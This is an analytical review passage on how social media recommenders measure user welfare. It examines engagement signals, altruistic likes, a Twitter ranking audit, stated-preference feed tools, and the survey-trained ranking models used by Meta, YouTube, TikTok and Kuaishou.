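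Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, simulated users whose decisions combine habit and planning. When the recommender was designed to maximise engagement, users for whom most content was highly addictive mostly came to overuse the platform at the expense of their long-term interests. Users for whom most content was not addictive gradually left and spent their time on healthier activities. Retention would therefore have been highest among the users who were worst off. Adding a second module that discouraged long sessions reduced addiction, but many users eventually left entirely. Training the two modules together produced more moderate use. Because the researchers wrote the rules these users follow, the simulation shows that high retention can accompany low welfare but can't establish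 how often this happens.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms. In the campaign it studied, 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. For a week in spring 2022, the platform slightly raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The boost ended for each user once one of the videos had appeared in their feed, so it changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos an average user receives in a day.

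Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the boosted group with 100,000 from the rest. About 18% of the boosted group received a reminder, versus 2% of the others.

| Time spent on the app | Campaign week | Later weeks |
|---|---|---|
| In total | +2.18% | about +1% for six weeks, then no clear difference |
| Between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | still +3.6% in the eighth week |

These averages include the many people who never saw a reminder, which was a clip of under thirty seconds asking viewers to go to bed. Luo and colleagues estimate that night use rose by 93% among people who saw one only because of the boost.

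They argue that the recommender had been showing some users too few celebrity videos to learn that those users enjoyed them. The reminders prompted these users to respond, and the recommender changed their feeds based on the responses. Several findings support this explanation. Categories that appealed to the same people as celebrity videos, such as games and anime, gained a larger share of recommendations, while books and news lost some. These shifts continued after the campaign. Viewing of live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't select, did not change.

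But the shifts between categories look too small to explain the extra viewing alone. Games, which gained the most, rose from 3.92% to about 4.07% of recommended videos. Most of the effect would have to come from better recommendations within categories, and people did watch a larger share of what the app recommended in almost every category. Luo and colleagues consider habit a less likely explanation because it would lead people to repeat what they already watched, not change the mix. That is a good argument about how the increase began, but a weaker one about the later weeks, when people who had become used to staying up might have continued even without a better feed.

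The experiment measured hours of use, and Luo and colleagues leave open how it affected welfare. If the recommender had learned what people like, v or q may have risen and users may have been better off. If it had learned what keeps people from putting the phone down at 3 a.m., p may have risen and users may have lost sleep for little benefit. A company that judged the campaign by continued use would call it a success in either case, although the campaign's stated purpose was to get people to bed.

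The experiment also shows why the timing of visits is hard to interpret. Whether users received a reminder depended on whether they had opened the app at night, and the reminder apparently affected what they saw for weeks. Past visits therefore influenced the content of later sessions, which Agarwal and colleagues' proof assumes doesn't happen. Surveys don't avoid these problems if a company chooses the questions because their answers predict retention.

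### Tempted users and kind users

Temptation fits into the earlier rule for liking as one more term. Let v again be what a post is worth to the viewer on reflection, and let m be the pull of the moment. A person engages when

v + m + αb + r > c

Both m and αb make the platform overestimate v. For watching, m is often large and αb is usually small. For likes and comments, αb can be large. All numbers in the invented example below are on the same scale.

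| | Value on reflection | Signal from watching | Signal from likes | Average of the signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip clip | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Friend's dull post | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Hobby video | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A platform that ranks by watching puts the gossip clip first. If it decides that watching is too impulsive and ranks by likes instead, it corrects that mistake but puts the friend's dull post first. Averaging the two signals produces a three-way tie. Using the lower of the two would put the hobby video first, but also penalise anything people enjoy without pressing like.

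Anwar and colleagues' method has this weakness because it treats ratings as more reflective than choices. Suppose a friend's short film has an enrichment of 3 and a temptation of 3, so that its choice score and its honest rating score are both 3. Out of kindness, the viewer gives it a 6. With the same weights as before, the platform would solve

0.25 × enrichment + 0.75 × temptation = 3

0.75 × enrichment + 0.25 × temptation = 6

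and get an enrichment of 7.5 and a temptation of 1.5. The film would look much like the documentary, something the viewer would benefit from but lacks the willpower to watch. A recommender that wanted to help people to overcome temptation would then have a reason to promote it. The rating was considered, as the method assumes, but the viewer was considering the friend's feelings. Anwar and colleagues intend their model mainly for services like YouTube and Netflix, where fewer of the videos come from friends, though viewers there may also give a small creator a generous rating.

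Agarwal and colleagues' method is less vulnerable to likes given out of kindness, because it uses likes only to help describe the items and estimates each person's tastes from when they return. But people can also return out of kindness. Someone may open Facebook every Sunday for years to support a cousin's posts, and the estimator would probably count these visits as evidence of utility. That may be wrong if the motive is commitment, in Sen's sense, rather than sympathy.

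The remedies for temptation don't help much here either. A reminder to take a break gives people a chance to reconsider and leave, but the kind viewer's wish to support the cousin is already deliberate. Asking people whether they regret the time they spent may identify the gossip viewer, but the kind viewer can truthfully say no and still not want to see another post like it.

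## An audit of Twitter's ranking, and feeds built from what users say they want

To learn whether someone enjoys a cousin's posts or only puts up with them out of kindness, a platform has to ask about the posts themselves. Smitha Milli, who had also led the work on latent value, asked Twitter users such questions. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al. 2023; published in PNAS Nexus in 2025) compared the tweets Twitter's ranking chose for each person with the newest tweets from the accounts that person followed.

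### How the audit worked

In February 2023, 806 US adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week installed a browser extension. It copied the first ten tweets in their ranked feed while covering the screen so that they would not see the tweets early. At the same time, the researchers gathered the ten newest tweets from accounts each participant followed. The two lists shared 2.35 tweets on average. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. They could take part up to four times, and the researchers collected 1,730 sets of answers.

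For each tweet, participants rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed and how the tweet made them feel. If they thought the tweet was about a political or social issue, they also said which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to people on the opposing side, and how it affected their view of the left and the right. The measure of user welfare was a stated preference. Participants said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like this one when they used Twitter, with "yes" counted as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1.

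Milli and colleagues published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. This matters because they tested 26 outcomes, and researchers who can choose among that many results afterwards will usually find something striking.

### More anger, but hardly more of what people wanted

| | Newest tweets | Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| All tweets: wanted | 62.6% | 64.8% |
| All tweets: unwanted | 13.4% | 13.3% |
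| Political tweets: wanted | 59.8% | 55.7% |
| Political tweets: unwanted | 16.2% | 22.0% |
| Political tweets: author at least slightly angry | 52% | 62% |
| Political tweets: hostile to the other side | 37% | 44% |

The researchers also report effects in standard deviations, based on how much participants' averages differed in the chronological feed. Twitter's ranking raised the anger expressed in tweets by 0.47 standard deviations overall and by 0.75 in political tweets. Hostility to the other side rose by 0.24, and readers felt 0.17 worse about their political opponents. The ranked tweets also made readers slightly happier (0.12). Participants wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the newest ones overall (0.06), but wanted the ranked political tweets less (−0.18).

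Some of these effects are smaller than they sound. Most tweets aren't angry at all, so an increase of 0.47 standard deviations took average anger from 0.35 to about 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 4. The ranking added about one unwanted tweet for every 17 political tweets it showed. Participants still wanted more than half of the political tweets in the ranked feed.

The small overall improvement is the more surprising result, because Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with a chronological one. A company that judged the ranking by time spent would therefore consider it a clear success, even though users reported getting hardly any more of what they wanted.

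A participant's own politics could affect which authors they see as angry or hostile. To check this, the researchers had OpenAI's language model GPT-4 label the same tweets, and the results were similar. But GPT-4's labels can't show whether a user wants a tweet, so the results on stated preferences rest on participants' answers alone.

A harder problem is that some of the differences between the ranked and chronological feeds may be due to special treatment of Elon Musk's account rather than to the weights on likes and replies. Musk owned Twitter at the time, and his tweets appeared 1,387 times in the ranked feeds (roughly 8% of those feeds) and 151 times in the chronological ones. During the study, the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter had changed its code to boost his tweets, which Musk denied.

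The audit also provides little evidence about altruistic likes. Only 53 of the 806 participants said they used Twitter mainly to stay connected with other people, compared with 393 who used it mainly for entertainment and 293 who wanted to stay informed. Because so few were there mainly for their friends, the gap between engagement and stated preference is more likely to come from anger and temptation than from kindness. A similar audit of Facebook in its early years might have found fewer unwanted political posts and more unwanted posts that people liked out of kindness, such as friends' baby photographs.

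People follow colleagues and relatives out of courtesy, just as they like their posts, and a chronological feed shows everything those accounts write. If participants followed many accounts for this reason, the chronological feed was a weak baseline, and the ranking's small advantage over it is even less impressive.

### Ranking the same tweets by users' answers

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They took the roughly twenty tweets each participant had rated and kept the ten rated highest, breaking ties at random. They also tried a version that took half a point off any tweet hostile to the other side. A hostile tweet the user wanted then scored 0.5, so it still ranked above any tweet the user was indifferent to. The table shows how all three rankings differ from the chronological feed, in standard deviations.

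| | Twitter's ranking | Stated preference | Stated preference, hostile tweets lose ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's anger | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Hostility to the other side | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Reader wants such tweets | +0.06 | +1.1 | +1.1 |

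The result in the last row holds almost by definition, because the simulation selected tweets using the same answers that it then averaged. A real platform would have to predict these answers for tweets nobody had rated, and would do less well. The other rows are more informative, because participants could have said they wanted angry tweets, and the simulated feed would then have been as angry as Twitter's.

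However, most of the simulated feed's reduction in hostility came from fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the side the reader opposed were about as common as under Twitter's ranking, at 33% of political tweets compared with 34%. The simulated feed also had the largest share of tweets that agreed with the reader's politics and the smallest share from political opponents.

Twitter's ranking had done better on this point for left-leaning participants: 16% of the political tweets in their ranked feed leaned right, compared with 8% in the chronological one. For right-leaning participants, the share from the left was 21% in both. It is debatable whether seeing more of the other side in this form is a benefit, since readers came away from the ranked tweets with a lower opinion of their opponents. But someone who thinks citizens should hear opposing arguments has a reason to object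 to a feed that removes them, even if every user is happier with it. A measure of each user's welfare does not capture that objection, which concerns public debate.

The version that penalises hostile tweets shows that a platform can avoid some of this drawback. It halved the share of political tweets attacking the reader's opponents, to 17%, without increasing the share of agreeable content, and users wanted its tweets just as much. This was possible because participants wanted nearly two-thirds of the tweets they rated, which left many ties. Suppose that a user wants 12 of 18 tweets, 3 of them hostile, and the feed shows ten of those 12. Choosing the ten at random would include 2.5 hostile tweets on average. If hostile tweets lose every tie, the feed includes the nine others and only one hostile tweet.

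The simulation selected from only about twenty tweets per person, and about half of those came from Twitter's ranking. Milli and colleagues suggest that users might welcome polite tweets from the other side if the pool contained more of them.

### Young adults choose news for an invented person

A smaller study seems to contradict the finding about opposing views. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. In an initial survey, participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much they wanted similar posts in their ideal news feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources, but did not engage with such posts more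 than with others.

The study included only people who had engaged with a low-quality post after giving that kind of content one coin or none, so it can't show how common such gaps are. The cutoff is also loose. An equal split of ten coins among eight posts would be 1.25 each, so someone who gives a post one coin may have no particular wish to avoid it.

In an interview about a week later, each participant chose one of three invented people: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. Participants described the values that should guide this person's feed, then built the feed from 15 posts, leaving out any they thought unsuitable. Kim and colleagues compared these feeds with one that ordered the same posts by the engagement they had received on Facebook. They measured similarity using rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top places in a ranking.

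The participants' feeds were less similar to the engagement order than randomly generated feeds were (p = 0.01). If participants had ignored popularity, their feeds should have been about as close to the engagement order as random ones, so they must have tended to put the most popular posts low or leave them out. They probably did this because they chose posts for accuracy and balance, and the popular posts in this collection did badly on both. The collection had only 15 posts, and another might have given a different result. The engagement order was also the same for everyone, unlike a real platform's feed.

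Four of the 20 participants behaved more like an engagement algorithm. Two did so deliberately because they imagined working for a company that wanted to keep people on its site. The other two wanted to build an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which news sources were reliable. So people can fail to get what they say they want even when they make every choice themselves.

Participants' feeds mixed left- and right-leaning sources about as much as the engagement order did. Kim and colleagues conclude that ranking by stated preference need not create echo chambers, which they contrast with the concern Milli and colleagues raised.

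The two results are compatible because the participants were answering different questions. Twitter users said what they wanted in their own feeds, while the young adults discussed values and then decided what an invented person ought to see. One of them explained that the feed "was balanced to show both sides" so that this person could form their own opinions. Many people would recommend balanced news to an 18-year-old while preferring to read their own side.

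The material differed too. Many of the opposing tweets in the audit attacked the reader's side, whereas the young adults were given a collection that the researchers had deliberately balanced and that included established outlets such as CNN and Fox News. With 20 participants, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate fall in exposure to opposing views. Asking the same people to use the same posts to build one feed for themselves and another for a stranger would show whether the purpose or the material made the difference.

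### Describing a feed in words

Asking users about individual posts is slow, and the answers don't cover posts nobody has rated. Several recent systems instead let people describe what they want in words, and use a language model to find posts that match. Users can also describe preferences that a like can't express, such as wanting to see everything their sister writes but no holiday photographs from anyone else.

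*BONSAI* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) describes Bonsai, a system that builds feeds for the social network Bluesky. The user starts by writing a short description of the feed they want. A language model turns this into a list of sources and of subjects to include or limit, which the user can edit. The model then scores each post from 0 to 10 for how well it fits, and Bonsai drops those that score zero. It ranks the remaining posts separately by relevance, recency and popularity, and combines the three rankings using weights that depend on which of four styles the user picks. Popularity is the number of likes plus three times the reposts and twice the replies. Altruistic likes can therefore still affect the feed, but the user's choice of style limits how much.

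Fifteen people used Bonsai for a median of 11 days. They found that it helped them discover posts and filter out irrelevant or toxic ones, but that it took more effort than they were used to. All but one of the participants were academics, who are probably more willing than most people to write instructions for a feed. Other people checked a sample of posts against the instructions and judged that 70% were relevant and 7% should have been excluded. The study shows that such feeds are feasible, but without a comparison group it can't show whether they leave people better off than an ordinary feed would.

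People often leave out things that matter to them when they describe the feed they want. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an interview helps. The 400 participants, all regular users of X in the United States, first wrote a description of a feed they would like. A random half then answered questions from a language model about the feed's purpose, its subjects and the qualities they wanted in a post. The other half wrote a second description with some written advice. A system built a feed from each description, using up to 20,000 Bluesky posts, and participants compared their two feeds.

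| | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written advice | 33% | 37% | 28% |

Interviewed participants liked 56% of the posts in the interview feed and disliked 22%. For the feed built from their own description, they liked 50% and disliked 28%. The reasons were often simple. For example, one person who asked for sports news got mostly soccer until the interviewer asked which sports they followed. Others found the interview feed too narrow or repetitive, perhaps because the interview encouraged them to ask for posts that were rare in the collection.

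The baseline was a feed built from a few written sentences, so the 48% figure is not evidence that people would prefer an interview feed to the one X or Instagram gives them. Popowski and colleagues also told participants that the system could not include posts by specific people, such as those they knew. This restriction removed most of the altruism problem from the experiment, but it also removed one of the main reasons people use social media.

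People's wishes also change, and few go back to update their settings. Compass (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026), a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, asks for preferences while people watch. For example, if a user watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, Compass might ask whether she wants to avoid such clips, and would remove them from her feed if she agreed. If she asks for more videos about scientific facts and they make up less than 6% of her videos over two days, Compass searches for some, then plays and likes them in a background tab so that YouTube's recommender will suggest more. If that doesn't work, it inserts suitable videos directly into her feed.

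Barua and colleagues tested Compass for ten days with 15 people they knew or reached by word of mouth. Eight used the full system. The other seven used a version that lacked the prompts and adjusted the feed only when they created a preference or pressed a button on a settings page. Videos that people had asked to see more of made up 49% of the feed with Compass and 20% without it. People with the full system revised their preferences an average of 11.5 times, while the other seven made one revision between them. One of the seven forgot the system was there.

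The study had only 15 participants, so these averages could change a good deal in a larger one. The comparison also favours Compass by design, since only the full system kept checking the feed and inserting videos. Users of the full system reported significantly more control over their feeds. They also rated their time as better spent, which is the study's closest measure of welfare, but that difference was not statistically significant.

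Compass has to send YouTube false engagement signals to convey a stated preference, which automates the steering likes described earlier. The recommender can't distinguish these likes from those of people who enjoyed the video, so it may use them to predict what similar users want. The creator also receives likes that don't reflect anyone's enjoyment. Compass wouldn't affect anyone else if it had a few hundred users, but it might if it had millions.

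By 2026, Instagram and Facebook also let people tell the apps what they wanted to see more or less of. These controls make false likes unnecessary, because the company can use the request directly. But they will help only people who use them. Barua and colleagues cite studies of similar tools showing that people seldom use buttons such as "not interested", and that only a small fraction of users build a custom feed where a platform supports it. One of the young adults whom Kim and colleagues interviewed complained that such options are often hidden in the settings. People may also give up on the buttons because they can't easily tell whether pressing them has any effect.

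### What a "yes" can mean

Asking people whether they want to see a post is supposed to remove the supportive motive that distorts likes. Whether it does depends on how they understand the question. Answering takes almost no effort, so the earlier rule for liking suggests that a person will say yes when

v + αb + r > 0

where v is now what seeing more such posts is worth to the person and r is what they gain by giving a respectable answer.

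In the Twitter audit, the author's benefit b could still affect participants' answers, even though those answers went to university researchers and could not bring any author more readers. Participants were asked what they wanted Twitter to show them, and people have to see a friend's tweets in order to like them, so someone who wants to keep supporting a friend can truthfully say yes. The question also included the author's username, which would remind participants whose tweet they were judging. With v = −0.2 and αb = 1.5, the person would say yes to tweets they would rather not read.

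A better question would still ask about the friend's posts but remove the need for support, such as "If this author already had all the attention and encouragement they needed, would you still want to see more posts like this?" That sets b to zero, so the person with v = −0.2 should now say no. Sympathy, in Sen's sense, would still affect the answer, but it belongs in a measure of the reader's own welfare. Asking whether people would want the same post from a stranger would be a worse test, because many people sincerely enjoy their sister's baby photographs but few want to see a stranger's.

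People may also say yes because they think a post is good for others, such as an appeal for blood donors. Separate questions let people express these motives in other answers.

| Question | What a "yes" should reflect |
|---|---|
| If this author already had all the support they needed, would you still want to see more posts like this? | The value of the posts to the person answering |
| Would you like this author to reach more people? | The wish to support the author |
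| Would it be good for other people to see more posts like this? | Beliefs about what benefits others |

Asking all three together should help, because people may be more comfortable admitting that they don't need to see a friend's posts if they have just said they want the friend to reach more people.

A platform could check whether the wording matters by randomly assigning people one of two versions of the question. Suppose 60% say yes to the audit's question about friends' posts, and 35% say yes to the version that removes the need for support. For strangers' posts, suppose the figures are 55% and 50%. The new wording lowers the share by 25 points for friends and 5 for strangers. The 20-point difference is an estimate of how much goodwill towards friends inflates the ordinary answer.

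The bias toward respectable answers is harder to remove by rewording the question. People may say they want investigative journalism because they would like to be the kind of person who reads it. Kim and colleagues tried to reduce this pressure by having participants choose for an invented person, but they acknowledge that this may have moved the answers further from how people think about their own feeds. Participants choosing for someone else also judge what is good for that person instead of what they want themselves, and a measure of welfare needs to avoid that substitution.

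The coin task is more promising because participants must give up coins for entertaining posts to give more to respectable ones, whereas participants in the audit could say yes to every tweet. A platform could give the choice consequences by having people pick posts for the next day's feed and then showing them those posts. Anyone who picked policy reports to impress the researchers would then get them in their own feed. Choosing a day ahead would probably also reduce temptation.

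But once survey answers affect what a platform shows, they can also affect authors. If users believe that saying yes will help a friend or a struggling creator reach more people, b is no longer zero, and some of them will say yes to help the author, as they now do when they press like.

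## Facebook Reels: training a ranking model on survey answers

Bonsai and Compass need users who are willing to write instructions or answer prompts, but Meta's approach on Reels requires no effort from most viewers. In January 2026, Meta described how it asks a small random sample of viewers whether a video matches their interests, then trains a model to predict how other viewers would answer. The predictions help rank videos even for people who never see a survey.

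### Surveys in ranking before 2026

YouTube had been doing something similar for years. It found in 2011 that people often clicked on videos they didn't go on to watch, so in 2012 it began to count watch time, and views immediately fell by 20%. YouTube said in 2021 that watch time is also flawed, because people can regret staying up late to watch random videos. It therefore asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and defines "valued watchtime" as time spent on videos that viewers give four or five. A model predicts these ratings for everyone, and YouTube checks its predictions against ratings held out of the training data.

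The ratings also help YouTube interpret other signals. If someone shares every video they watch, including ones they give one or two stars, the system gives little weight to their shares. This should also work for someone who shares everything a friend's band releases, provided they rate the weaker songs honestly.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop of platform staff and academics. Five of the seven platforms there were already using surveys about individual posts or videos. The answers were hard to predict. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so its predictions accounted for roughly 4% of the variation. Some of the remaining variation probably comes from mood and chance, which no model could predict.

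Participants had also learned that survey answers depend heavily on wording. For example, "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" can get quite different answers. On five-point scales, most people choose four or five, so ratings of whether a video was worth their time barely distinguish good videos from excellent ones. One YouTube survey addressed this by offering four favourable answers, from "good" to "absolutely outstanding", and only one unfavourable answer.

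Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. Meta has since published some evidence.

### From one question to a ranking score

Meta asks viewers in a random share of sessions, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta gets thousands of answers a day and weights them to correct for bias in who received the survey and who chose to answer. It then converts each answer to either match or no match.

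A few thousand answers a day are far too few to train a large ranking model from scratch. Meta instead trains a small one, the User True Interest Survey (UTIS) model, on top of the main model's existing predictions. For a user u and a video i, it estimates roughly

P(match | u, i) = f(predicted like, predicted share, predicted watch time, …, other features)

The other features describe the video and the user's behaviour and interests. The main model has already condensed a very large record of behaviour into a few predictions, so the small model only has to learn how those predictions relate to people's survey answers. The answers largely determine how much each type of interaction counts, whereas in 2017 Facebook's employees decided this by assigning points to each one.

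Meta uses the estimate at two stages. In the final ranking, it is added to the formula that scores each video, so likely matches get a modest boost and unlikely ones move down. Earlier, Meta uses the estimates to revise its profile of each person's interests and to train the models that search for candidate videos. The earlier stage matters because the final ranking can't promote a niche video that the search never found.

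Meta tested the system on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, total engagement rose by 5.2% and violations of content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta also reports higher retention but gives no figure.

### What the precision figures measure

Social Media Today reported that the surveys raised the system's "alignment with true user interests" from 48.3% to more than 70%, but these figures are two different measures. The 48.3% is the precision of an older rule for identifying people's interests, meaning the share of its predicted matches that viewers agreed were matches. The figure above 70% is the new model's accuracy, meaning the share of all its predictions that were right, including predictions of no match. Precision rose from 48.3% to 63.2%, and accuracy rose from 59.5% to 71.5%.

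Together, these figures imply that viewers considered about 39% of the videos in the test a match. From this, we can estimate the results for every 1,000 answers.

| | Older rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted matches | 369 | 411 |
| Predicted matches that viewers confirmed | 178 | 260 |
| Real matches missed | 215 | 133 |
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |

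The older rule was a weak baseline. Predicting "no match" for every video would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the rule, although it would be useless for finding videos to recommend. According to the abstract of Meta's paper, in RecSys' *Wednesday Poster Session*, such rules sort videos into clusters and infer interests from past engagement with each cluster, which can trap them in a feedback loop.

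The survey model is clearly better, but viewers said that more than a third of the videos it identified as matches didn't match their interests. These percentages measure how well each method distinguishes matches from misses, not the share of videos in people's feeds that match their interests.

### Correcting for who answers

People who answer a survey may differ from those who ignore it. Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues at Google found that users answered about 2% of surveys and were more likely to answer when they were satisfied (*Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, 2020). A model trained on the raw answers would therefore overestimate satisfaction.

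The usual correction is to estimate each person's chance of answering and weight their answer by its inverse. In training, the model then minimises

Σ error(u, i) / P(answers | u, i)

where the sum runs over the surveys that people answered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform sends 1,000 surveys to frequent users and 1,000 to occasional users. Of the frequent users, 40 answer and 28 report a match. Of the occasional users, 10 answer and 4 report a match. The raw share is 32 out of 50, or 64%. The correction counts each frequent user's answer 25 times and each occasional user's 100 times, which gives 1,100 matches out of 2,000, or 55%.

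People who were very unlikely to answer the survey can get such large weights that one careless answer counts as thousands. Christakopoulou and colleagues limited the weights to prevent this, which left some bias in place.

TikTok has used the same correction. In *USM*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained a separate model to predict who would submit an answer, partly from how many surveys the person had answered before. With the correction, TikTok's satisfaction model made better predictions for the quarter of respondents who had seemed least likely to answer. But all of these people did answer, so the test didn't measure whether the correction improves predictions for people who never do.

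The correction also fails when the platform has no record of why people don't answer. Suppose a platform sends 1,000 surveys about friends' videos, and 200 of these videos match the viewer's interests. Viewers with a match answer 2% of the time, giving 4 favourable answers. The others are reluctant to say anything unkind and answer only 0.75% of the time, giving 6 unfavourable ones. If the platform knows only that people answer 1% of surveys about friends' videos, it will weight all ten answers equally and estimate that 40% of the videos are matches, twice the true share. The same reluctance would keep people from clicking "See less often" on a friend's tweet.

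Nonresponse can also distort a comparison between two rankings. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) deals with experiments in which the new version changes who answers the survey.

Suppose half of the viewers in each group are satisfied, and 3% of satisfied viewers and 2% of the others answer the survey. If 1,000 viewers are surveyed under the old ranking, 15 of the 25 answers are favourable, or 60%. If the new ranking raises the response rate among satisfied viewers to 3.4%, 17 of the 27 answers are favourable, or 63%. That is a relative increase of 5%, although nobody is more satisfied. Meta's 5.4% could be entirely real, but ratings from such a test need to be corrected separately in each group for who chooses to answer.

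### Asking people whether they will come back

*Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 paper from Meta by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, tried a different question, which asked people how likely they were to return to the app "to view more posts like this". It compared the answers with those to the interest question and to a question about whether the video was worth the viewer's time. Each question went to separate samples in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025 and received about 59,000 to 76,000 answers. The surveys appeared at random, including after videos that people had skipped.

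The researchers then predicted whether each person would return the next day and watch more than a minimal number of videos. Their baseline model used 28 days of past activity, behaviour on the day of the survey, details of the video and demographics. They added the answers from one survey question at a time.

| | Accuracy, all users | Accuracy, users with little recorded activity |
|---|---|---|
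| No survey answer | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Likely to return | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Worth your time | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Matches interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the return question produced a statistically significant improvement. This is consistent with Meta's report that the interest question improved retention, because a question may do little to predict who returns tomorrow and still help a platform choose videos that make people slightly more likely to return.

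The return question may also predict well for a reason that has little to do with the video. Someone who opens the app every morning will probably say they are likely to return no matter what they just watched, and someone about to go camping may say they are unlikely to. The baseline accounts for much of the habit but not for plans like the camping trip, so prediction alone can't show that better videos brought people back.

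An experiment on the live feed is more informative. Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model to predict the answers, leaving out neutral ones, and changed a video's ranking score only when the prediction p was fairly confident:

- if p > 0.76, add α
- if p < 0.38, subtract β × (0.38 − p)
- otherwise, leave the score unchanged

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.5 (both invented), a video with a prediction of 0.80 gains 0.05 and one with 0.30 loses 0.04. The researchers chose the thresholds so that about 80% of the boosted predictions and 60% of the demoted ones would be correct. Demotions would therefore be wrong more often, but a video just below the demotion threshold loses very little.

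The experiment lasted 14 days and produced these changes.

| Outcome | Change (%), with 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030 ± 0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169 ± 0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188 ± 0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36 ± 0.11 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6 ± 1.3 |

Sessions rose by about one in every 3,300, an increase only just larger than its margin of error. Reports and "not interested" feedback fell much more, and these falls are better evidence that users benefited, though the model used signs of negative feedback as inputs, which made such feedback easier to reduce.

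Two weeks may be too short to judge either kind of effect. Cunningham and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment that removed some measures of content quality from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active on most metrics, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish any longer-term value to users.

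### Predicting answers from engagement

Surveys are rare because they interrupt people. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He et al., 2026) reports that Kuaishou, the Chinese company behind Kwai, shows a survey on about 0.5% of video views and that people respond to fewer than 2% of those surveys, which is less than one answer per 10,000 views. A model has to predict the answers for the remaining views, and it relies heavily on the engagement data that the survey was supposed to correct.

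Predicting survey answers from engagement signals isn't necessarily circular, because a model can learn from combinations of signals. Suppose people often like videos they barely watch, and say in surveys that these videos don't interest them. The model can learn that a high chance of a like combined with a low expected watch time predicts low interest, which neither signal shows alone. But if two videos have identical inputs, the model must give them identical scores, even if viewers would answer differently. Adding a new input might fix this, but collecting more survey answers would not.

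Bakhshi and colleagues found that answers to the return question share little information with any single engagement signal. They see this as an advantage because it means the survey adds new information. The small overlap also makes answers harder to predict for people who haven't answered. Combining many signals will recover some of what each one misses, but the live feed benefits only from the part of the answers the model can predict.

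The predictions are also hard to check, because researchers need several survey answers from the same person to see whether a model can rank videos for that person, and hardly anybody gives that many. Yu and colleagues therefore tested whether TikTok's satisfaction model gave higher scores to videos that the person had liked, shared or saved. Li and colleagues likewise argued that Kuaishou's survey was valid because engagement was above average on videos that people called satisfying and below average on those they didn't. Some agreement with engagement is reassuring, but a model would do worse on these tests if it correctly gave a low score to a video that someone had liked only to be polite.

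Li and colleagues addressed a different part of the problem. There is so much behavioural data that it can outweigh the survey answers during training. They gave the answers a small set of parameters that the behavioural data couldn't change. A further training step nudged the main ranking towards videos that people had called satisfying. In a seven-day test on two parts of the app, satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and forwarding rose by about 2% on both. The method keeps the survey answers from being outweighed, but it doesn't fill in missing ones.

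### How the model could discount a supportive like

In the earlier example, 10 of the 40 people who liked the friend's post wanted more like it, compared with 12 of the 15 who liked the hobby video. The platform could use a survey to find out how many people who like a post or video want more like it, but the model can use the answers only if it has information that distinguishes the friend's post from the hobby video.

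Suppose the model's only input is the predicted chance of a like. Across both items, 22 of the 55 likers want more, so the model learns to multiply that chance by 0.40. If it also knows whether a friend posted the item, it can learn one multiplier for friends' posts and another for other posts.

| | Predicted like | Score from likes alone | Score with friendship as an input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's post | 0.40 | 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16 | 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10 |
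| Hobby video | 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.06 | 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12 |

With likes alone, the survey model repeats the original mistake of putting the friend's post first, but it puts the hobby video first once it has the extra input. The main model may already use friendship to predict the like, but its prediction of 0.40 wouldn't show that friendship was the reason, so the survey model couldn't discount it without the extra input.

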